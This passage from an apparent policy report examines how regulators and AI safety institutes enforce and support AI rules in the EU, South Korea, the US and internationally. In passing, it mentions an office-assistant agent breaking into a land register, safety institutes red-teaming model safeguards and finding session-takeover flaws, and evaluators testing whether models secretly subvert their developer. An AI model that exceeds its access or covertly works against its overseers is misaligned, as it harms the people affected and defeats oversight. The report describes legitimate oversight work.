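*EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that some developers received no letter because, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. This is consistent with Ayres and Braithwaite's approach, in which companies that cooperate avoid the next step. It also saves the Office from asking for information it already has.

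However, the fine for misleading answers applies to formal requests, so the exemption leaves the Office with less protection against a developer that misleads it in an informal meeting. Outsiders also can't tell whether a developer was exempted because its answers were good or because it was pleasant to deal with. The Office could reduce both problems by ending each dialogue with a short formal request for the developer to confirm the main facts in writing.

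The year of dialogue did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The complaint is slightly unfair to the dialogues, because OpenAI itself connected its agents with the attack only a day before it told the public. A better criticism, if true, would be that the earlier warnings inside OpenAI, from May onwards, did not reach the Office.

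Researchers and campaigners had already urged the Commission to use its new powers firmly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. But the Commission also faces pressure to hold back. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Such threats could make the Commission's own threats less credible, especially as most frontier developers are American.

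The AI Office has sources of information besides developers. It has opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on somebody else's model. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also alert it to a dangerous model. These outsiders make it harder for the Office to quietly overlook a problem, but unlike Ayres and Braithwaite's third party, they have no role in the negotiations.

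### The Office's powers over AI systems

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, gave the Office further powers when it took effect on 27 July 2026 (text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). When the same company or group makes both a model and the system built on it, the Office now supervises the system too, with some exceptions such as law enforcement. This rule would cover the land-register agent if its maker had also made the underlying model and offered the agent in the EU.

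The Office can enter the company's premises in the EU, question its staff and order it to keep its records. As with models, it can talk to the company before demanding changes and can accept binding commitments. A company that breaks its commitments or refuses an inspection may have to pay up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it does not comply. For a company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, that is up to €5 million a day.

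The Office can also recover all its costs, including staff time, from a company it finds in breach. This is useful for small regulators, but it covers only investigations that find a breach and doesn't help a regulator that can't afford to start one.

A national authority can ask the Office to investigate one of these systems, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Some developers have kept logs for only 30 days by default, so evidence could disappear before the authority got an answer. The order to keep records therefore needs to come at the start, before the Office decides whether to take the case.

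### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test an AI system under a regulator's supervision before putting it on the market. The company and the regulator agree on a plan, which can include tests on real users. Each EU country must have at least one sandbox, either its own or one shared with other countries, by 2 August 2027. The Commission may provide advice and tools for running sandboxes. The AI Office may also open its own, where smaller companies get priority.

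Sandbox participants also avoid administrative fines if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. They remain liable for any damage they do to other people.

Suppose a company is testing software that picks out benefit claims for fraud checks. The authority recommends a way to test it for bias, and the company follows the advice. The method misses a fault, and the software wrongly flags hundreds of disabled claimants. The company pays no fine under the AI Act, but the claimants can still sue it. If the company had quietly left disabled people out of the test to save money, it would have lost its protection from fines.

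This arrangement makes it safer for a company to tell the regulator about a problem, and because the protection is conditional, the company has a reason to keep cooperating. But the regulator has to judge whether the company followed the regulator's own advice. If that advice was bad, officials may prefer to blame the company, or to overlook a breach that would draw attention to their mistake. A written record of each piece of advice would help a court or another authority decide.

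A sandbox also takes up much of the regulator's time for each company, so it suits a new product with an unusual risk better than it suits thousands of firms with routine questions, such as which form to fill in. The European Commission offers those firms a service that takes less staff time, described in its *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025).

### Help for national authorities

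National authorities enforce the AI Act for most other systems, and they can draw on several sources of expertise under the law. The European Commission's *Article 84* requires the Commission to designate testing support structures, which test AI products and give authorities independent technical advice on request. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures* quotes the lawmakers' purpose, which includes strengthening member states' capacities. Authorities can also consult the scientific panel, though they may have to pay its experts at the rate the Commission pays. For its own work, the Commission has a contract with METR and has sought bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with one part dedicated to evaluating agents.

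The Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) asked for help before the AI Act had passed. In October 2023 the European Commission launched a project with UNESCO to help the RDI design a system for supervising AI. According to the Commission's *Commission supports the Netherlands in setting up national Artificial Intelligence supervision system* (2023), the project would provide a review of existing practice, a set of supervision scenarios and on-the-spot assistance. Other countries' authorities could take part.

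The European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities* lists what the project had delivered by the end of 2025. More than 700 civil servants from over 15 EU countries had attended training in person, and eight specialised online modules had more than 200 registrations. Participants worked on realistic cases, including an algorithm that decides on unemployment benefits and a chatbot for public offices. UNESCO produced a training toolkit, a map of the steps a company takes to comply with the Act, and a board game about supervision. The project also contributed to a global network of AI supervisors.

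There is little evidence of the effect of UNESCO's training. Of those who gave feedback, 97 per cent said the training met their needs, and all said the case studies had improved their understanding. But people who liked a course are more likely to fill in its questionnaire, and officials who enjoyed a case study may still be unable to run an investigation. UNESCO could have tested some of the authorities with a staged incident before the training and another six months later, and compared their results with those of authorities still waiting for a place.

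Participants in UNESCO's project seem to have understood the difference between knowledge and capacity. *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), a collection of papers from the project, describes a meeting where they stressed that authorities need "new reflexes" as well as new legal powers. In one paper, Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute proposes that new supervisors start by naming someone to lead oversight and building a library of past cases. They could add a monitoring unit later. He doubts that aviation and nuclear safety are good models for AI, because nobody can specify an AI system's behaviour as fully as an engineer can specify a machine. This is a serious problem for certifying AI systems, but much less of one for checking whether an authority responds when contacted.

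Training also could not make governments set up their authorities on time. They had until 2 August 2025 to designate them and a single point of contact for market supervision. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 countries had told the Commission who their contact was, according to a briefing from the European Parliament's think tank that 高 cites. The delay suggests that many governments lacked trained officials and had also not decided whom to designate, a decision UNESCO could not make for them. It is a poor measure of skill, though, since a country may have good testers before it finishes the paperwork.

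### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that help choose employees or control medical devices. These duties include managing risks, testing for accuracy and keeping logs. For systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, the Omnibus delayed the start by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the duties start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

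Lack of readiness was the reason that lawmakers gave. The law's preamble mentions late technical standards, late guidance and late national authorities, and argues that starting anyway would have raised companies' costs too much. Parliament passed the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the purpose of the delay as ensuring that standards and support measures are in place. (Lawmakers also wanted to make the rules simpler and help European businesses, so it was probably not their only motive.)

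Most of the delayed preparation was on the public side. A company can't easily show that its software meets an unfinished standard, and there may be no authority for it to consult. Chayes and Chayes would see a strong case for more time. Companies got more time partly because governments missed their own deadline. The amendment adds no penalty for those governments, though the Commission can take them to court over the missed deadline.

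The delay will also have permanent effects. A high-risk system on the market before the new date has to meet the duties only if its design later changes significantly. Copies sold after that date are also exempt if the type and model stay the same. Companies therefore have up to sixteen more months to launch systems that may never have to comply. Software changes often, so many of these systems will eventually lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

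Some of the support arrives only shortly before the duties do:

- guidelines on combining the Act with product-safety rules by 1 August 2027;
- national sandboxes by 2 August 2027;
- guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027;
- duties for the first group of high-risk systems on 2 December 2027.

A company that waits for a sandbox place would have four months at most to find and correct faults in its system. That may be enough time to make a small correction, but not to fix a system whose training data turn out to be unsuitable.

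The postponement matters less for AI agents than it might seem. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that whether an agent counts as high-risk depends mostly on its intended use. A general office assistant that broke into a land register might never have come under the postponed duties.

### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea's framework law on AI took effect as scheduled on 22 January 2026, but the science ministry announced that it would impose no fines for at least a year. The ministry opened a support desk for companies with questions about the law. It also planned to limit investigations during that period to exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights.

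The penalties were mild to begin with. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. It applies to companies that fail to give users a required notice about AI, foreign companies that fail to appoint a required local representative, and companies that disobey an order to correct a breach. A developer that neglects its safety duties would therefore get an order first and face a fine only if it disobeyed.

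A fine of $20,000 gives a frontier developer almost no reason to comply, so the ministry loses little deterrence by suspending it. An order to correct a breach, and the embarrassment of receiving one, are probably more effective. For a start-up with five employees, the fine is a real cost, and a year of free advice may be worth more than anything the ministry could collect.

The pause in most investigations is a bigger loss. A ministry that doesn't investigate will not learn which companies are struggling and which have done nothing, except from those that contact the support desk. It could have investigated a random sample of companies and promised not to fine them for what it found. Its inspectors would have gained practice, and the ministry would have learned what advice to offer.

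### Private assessors in California and Illinois

Some American states would rely on private assessors for expertise their governments lack. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general license private assessors to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a legal defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill would also have let assessors withdraw certificates and the attorney general withdraw assessors' licences.

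This form of help is unusual because it protects the company from other people's claims instead of improving its skills. Like an EU sandbox, SB 813 promises protection on certain conditions, but from lawsuits rather than fines. A developer could lose a valuable certificate, and the studies that Tallberg cites found that threats to withdraw assistance worked especially well. But if an assessor had been careless, an injured person would bear the loss.

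California's more modest AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, so officials and customers could find out who was doing the work. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. Compulsory audits give auditors reliable customers and so encourage people to enter the profession, an incentive that Dias's interviewees found missing in countries without AI laws. But developers then have to find qualified auditors before there are many of them, and some may settle for a firm that mainly writes reports.

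Private assessors get their income from the companies they assess. If several compete for the same few developers, the strictest may lose its customers. The EU has not fully avoided this problem either. When a high-risk system under the AI Office needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission can delegate the tests to private bodies, which the company pays directly. The Commission can cancel the delegation at once if the work is poor, but it has to be able to recognise poor work, which a state that hires no experts of its own will struggle to do.

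### How the laws escalate

| Scheme | What triggers a stronger step | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Dialogue does not settle the matter, or the developer stays out of it | The Office sets one in each request; at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| EU, systems under the AI Office | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, or broken commitments | Up to four months to answer a national authority's request | The AI Office |
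| EU, sandboxes | The company departs from the plan or from the guidance | National sandboxes must open by 2 August 2027 | Usually the national authority |
| South Korea | A breach of certain duties, or disobeying an order to correct one | No fines before 22 January 2027 at the earliest | The science ministry |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | The developer no longer meets the assessor's standards | None for joining, because it is voluntary | The private assessor, under the attorney general |

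The EU's trigger for models leaves the most to officials' judgement. Officials can treat an honest mistake differently from an evasion, but a developer can't know how many unsatisfactory meetings it may have before the Office sends a formal request. South Korea's date is easy to understand, but it applies equally to companies that spent the year preparing and companies that did nothing. A regulator could combine the two approaches by extending the grace period only for companies that had filed a plan and met its deadlines, as the ozone regime did for governments.

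### What a postponed penalty does

Delaying penalties helps if somebody uses the time to make compliance cheaper, but does harm if companies conclude that they may never be penalized. With both help and more inspectors, the company with the fraud-checking software weighed a €350,000 test against a €400,000 expected penalty and ran the test.

Suppose the government has just postponed the penalty by a year, and managers think there is a 20 per cent chance that it will do so again. The expected penalty falls to €320,000, so the company decides not to prepare. In this example, it would make the same decision at any chance above 12.5 per cent. But if the extra year produces a technical standard that cuts the cost of the test to €250,000, the company will prepare despite the chance of another postponement.

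Under the Commission's original proposal for the Omnibus, the high-risk duties would have applied after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on fixed dates at the latest. The final law has only the fixed dates. That is probably better, because companies help write the standards and could have gained more time under the original plan if the work went slowly. The risk is that the standards will still be unfinished in December 2027, and lawmakers will face the same choice again with less credibility.

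The year without enforcement for model developers is the best evidence so far, and it is mixed. Most of the leading developers signed the code and talked to the AI Office. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, calls the supervision in that period very cooperative. But more than 30 companies reached the end of the year without publishing a training summary or joining the dialogues. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and some may have had no duty to publish yet, since models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. We can't say how many were waiting for the threat of penalties without knowing how many fall into each of these groups.

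Because the summaries have to be public, anyone can test the effect of the formal requests by counting how many missing summaries companies published in the six months after August 2026 and comparing that with the six months before. A sharp rise among companies whose duty had not changed would suggest that they could have complied earlier. If summaries are still missing, the Commission will have to find out whether those companies need more help or a fine.

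## AI institutes and international bodies that cannot compel

Most organisations that offer help with AI evaluation cannot punish anyone who declines it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done more than most bodies without legal powers, so its record shows what help alone can achieve with frontier developers.

### How Britain's institute helps developers

Under voluntary agreements, AISI receives models before release. It tests what a model can do, tries to get past its safeguards, and reports the weaknesses to the developer, which decides what to fix.

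Two company accounts from September 2025 describe this work. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, OpenAI explains how AISI's testers attacked the safeguards meant to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons, and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that one of the testers' attacks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards.

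In these cases, developers accepted help and acted on it quickly without the threat of a fine. But the developers chose what to publish, and they had little reason to disclose weaknesses they had not fixed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. AISI could make that figure more informative by publishing the share that developers fixed within, say, thirty days.

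AISI also gives away its tools. Independent evaluators and several other national institutes already use Inspect, its software for running evaluations. In 2026 AISI added an Engineering Playbook, which it showed to other institutes at a meeting in Seoul. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British assistance. A regulator that has learned to use Inspect keeps that skill even if a developer stops cooperating with Britain, though it still has to decide which tests suit its own country.

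### The dispute over access

In September 2026 AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said this was because only a set of American organisations could use the model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. De Zoete added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

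Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official told Politico the administration wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

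The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the White House had dropped the request. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping to bring ministers and technology executives together.

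By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, AISI regained access after 17 days. That is quick for a diplomatic dispute, but testing before release may have to fit into less than a week. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a presidential order from June that asks developers to give the American government up to 30 days of access before release. If British testers had to wait for the Americans to finish, a developer could release its model the next day, leaving AISI no time to test it first.

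The companies' own government caused the interruption, so the episode is weak evidence about how long developers would cooperate if left to themselves. It is stronger evidence that an institute without powers depends on the developers' government as well as on the developers. The right of access that the Commons committee wants would have helped only up to a point, because a company would have faced a British order and an American request at the same time. Britain could have kept the model off its market, but it would then have had to go without the model. Narayan said that a country relying on somebody else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

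### The international network

UK AISI coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and members renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025.

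One of its joint tests examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the UK as the leaders and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants. It does not list the American institute. The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. A language model and human reviewers scored the answers. Both the safeguards and the reliability of the automatic scoring varied between languages.

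That second finding matters to a small regulator because automatic scoring makes large tests affordable. If the scorer misjudges answers in the local language, the regulator needs speakers of that language to check samples by hand.

A later exercise tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the exercise's purpose as building better shared methods. Neither exercise was an inspection, and no developer faced a consequence for a poor result.

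In July 2026 the network finished its first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses. Its advice covers four subjects:

- defining what an evaluation is for and choosing suitable tests;
- keeping the settings and scoring consistent, so that others can compare the results;
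- adjusting the method until the model shows its full ability;
- keeping logs and finding errors in the test itself.

This would help the regulator in the land-register case commission a test and judge the result. It would be less useful for testing the agent itself, which has to act inside a computer system as well as answer questions. The members plan to address agents next.

Three institutes published shorter pieces alongside the document. Singapore's explains how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions. Canada's argues for openness about methods, except for details that would help an attacker. The French piece is the most useful for a regulator with little money. It recommends first asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then running a cheap test to see whether an expensive one is worthwhile.

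Kenya is the clearest case of a smaller member gaining something. It joined institutes with far more money in a test that included one of its national languages. Taking part built lasting capacity only if Kenyan officials can now run such a test themselves. They would also need someone with the power to act on the result.

The network can offer this help only while its members see a benefit in it. The American standards agency, NIST (2026), has said that its institute will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions. Most countries, including China and India, are not members.

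### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Developers have also promised to host "embedded evaluators", outside researchers who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish (The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). The companies worried that staff working inside one company could carry its secrets to another. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential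 information, not to approve whole reports.

Anthropic has since given six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access to internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. METR, so far the only evaluator at the top level, can report on the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

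This is better than the terms of the summer pilot at OpenAI, where company staff accompanied the two reviewers, who could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but METR, unlike those inspectors, has no legal right to stay.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Accenture, was less reassuring. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should take this role.

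OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice. They will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
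4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. That condition could protect readers from rumours, but it also makes pressure from managers hard to report, because such pressure often leaves little trace outside conversation. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may still report that it refused.

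In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Each evaluator gets only the access its assessment needs, so it may never see a problem that nobody thought to include. But four teams with defined questions may produce clearer answers than one team with a broad assignment.

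Evaluators who can publish without permission have a weak way to penalize a developer, because customers, investors and regulators may react to what they report. The right to publish therefore matters more than the laptop or the office. A developer can still decline to renew the agreement, which gives evaluators who want to return a reason to be lenient.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, and nobody can enforce it in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor.

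CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the administration met the companies again on 3 December and set dates.

| Layer of the accord | What the company promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
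| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix faults | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls from outside | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Nine weeks after the signing, the main joint result was therefore a timetable. The embedded evaluators are more substantial, and OpenAI counts its November agreements towards its commitments under the accord. However, Amodei and Altman made their promises before the accord existed, so this progress is not entirely due to the accord.

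The dates are useful because anyone can check in January whether each company has named an auditor. They are much less useful for judging quality, since a company can choose an undemanding auditor and have a board committee meet only once. Signing may also carry some legal risk. The US Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an inquiry into AI companies, can act against firms that mislead consumers, and a false public claim about safety audits might count as misleading them.

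The government could still require more than the accord does. Its AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, a duty the accord's four layers don't include. The task force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The signatories have agreed that the accord's measures may eventually become law.

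### What the UN and China have promised and delivered

In July 2026 all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The two goals overlap in a country that needs skilled officials before it can regulate anything, but they can compete for money. A government can count a new data centre as capacity building even if its regulator has no analysts.

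The UN's largest plan is a global fund for AI. An advisory body recommended one in 2024, and in February 2026 the secretary-general, António Guterres, set a target of $3 billion for skills, data and computing power. That much money would pay for many small regulators, but contributions would be voluntary, and no ministry can rely on the fund to hire permanent staff until donors commit money for several years. The Geneva dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

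UNESCO has helped on a smaller scale. It has trained officials in Europe and helped dozens of governments assess how ready they are for AI. It also convenes a Global Network of AI Supervising Authorities. The regulator in the land-register case could use such a network to find colleagues who know how to get a reply from a foreign developer. But those colleagues would not have to help, and the network cannot make the developer answer.

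China has made capacity building central to its AI diplomacy. It led the UN's 2024 resolution on the subject and promised ten training programmes, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Chinese officials also released an action plan covering eight areas, from computing to security. A Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models.

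The signatures show demand for an alternative to Western institutions, but not how much help a signatory will receive or whether that help will go to regulators or to customers of Chinese technology. Donors on either side could clarify this by publishing how many regulatory posts they pay for and which tests those officials have run since.

### Proposals for a body that can help and punish

**Certifying national regulators.** *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization modelled partly on ICAO. It would set standards for how countries supervise civilian AI and certify the countries that meet them. Its auditors would examine each country's regulation, so they wouldn't have to inspect every company. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chain includes AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse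 to sell those countries the specialised chips that AI needs.

The audits could show donors which capacities a country lacks, as ICAO's do. The threat would also mainly affect the governments that supervise developers. A small country that only uses AI would have few AI exports to lose, although a ban on chips could still hurt it.

The organisation could not impose the threatened ban itself, so the threat's force would depend on how many importing countries joined in. Suppose a country's developers earn €12 billion a year in profit abroad, and proper supervision would cost them and their government €6 billion a year. The ban would cost them more than supervision only if the countries enforcing it provided more than half of that foreign profit. Each of those countries would also lose software that its own companies use, so each would prefer the others to go first.

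The United States and China could refuse certification because foreign auditors would judge how they regulate an industry both consider vital to their security. They might accept it if it gave their companies easier access to foreign markets, but a government whose companies already have that access has less to gain.

In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international authority, like the IAEA, for AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

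The nuclear agency both helps countries and inspects them. It trains officials and supplies equipment. If a country breaks its safeguards agreement, the agency's board can suspend that help and report the country to the UN Security Council. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The system failed with North Korea, which expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the main treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

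An AI agency would find it harder to enforce rules on the countries that matter most, the United States and China. According to the UN's scientific panel, whose report Tanner and colleagues summarise, the United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Both can veto sanctions in the Security Council. The nuclear treaty avoided a similar conflict by letting five powers keep their weapons and accept inspections voluntarily. A similar arrangement for AI would exempt most of the developers it was meant to control.

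Inspectors would also need a reliable way to find out what a data centre is computing without learning the company's secrets. Wasil's proposed emergency centre would avoid much of this difficulty, since governments could use it to exchange warnings without agreeing to inspections.

**A platform under the UN.** A year before its readiness assessment, the World Internet Conference's programme published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), which sets out a broader plan. The platform would give developing countries long-term help with training, regulation and standards, modelled on the WHO's capacity-building programmes and the World Trade Organization's (WTO) technical assistance to trade officials. Special funds and bonds could finance it, and countries that met agreed targets could receive debt relief.

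The plan adds several forms of pressure. Regular reviews would assess whether commitments were kept, and the results would affect countries' reputations. Governments and companies could take disputes to arbitration. In an emergency, countries would jointly suspend dangerous research, halt a model's deployment or restrict the flow of money and technology. A platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly would coordinate these measures, and treaties could gradually make the duties binding.

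The reviews are the easiest part of the plan to create and also the easiest for a powerful country to ignore. The WTO's trade policy reviews, one of the plan's models, deliberately have no role in enforcement. The WTO's dispute system does have that role, but the United States has blocked appointments to the system's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. The WHO's emergency committees, another model, advise on recommendations that governments can disregard.

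Only the country where the developer or its computers are located could order a model halted, because the UN General Assembly cannot bind its members on such matters. The United States is unlikely to agree. President Trump called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", and the plan criticises technology export controls, which the United States uses against China. China supports a central role for the UN, but the plan also stresses national sovereignty, and China seems unlikely to let other governments stop an experiment in a Chinese laboratory.

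Smaller countries could try a limited form of certification without waiting for either power. A group of them could agree to buy AI systems for public use only from developers that promise to preserve their logs after an incident and let a shared team of evaluators test the systems. A developer that refused would lose the contracts, and the buyers would not need a treaty or a Security Council vote. The contracts would have to be valuable enough to make cooperating worthwhile for the developer, so the group would need a few large buyers.
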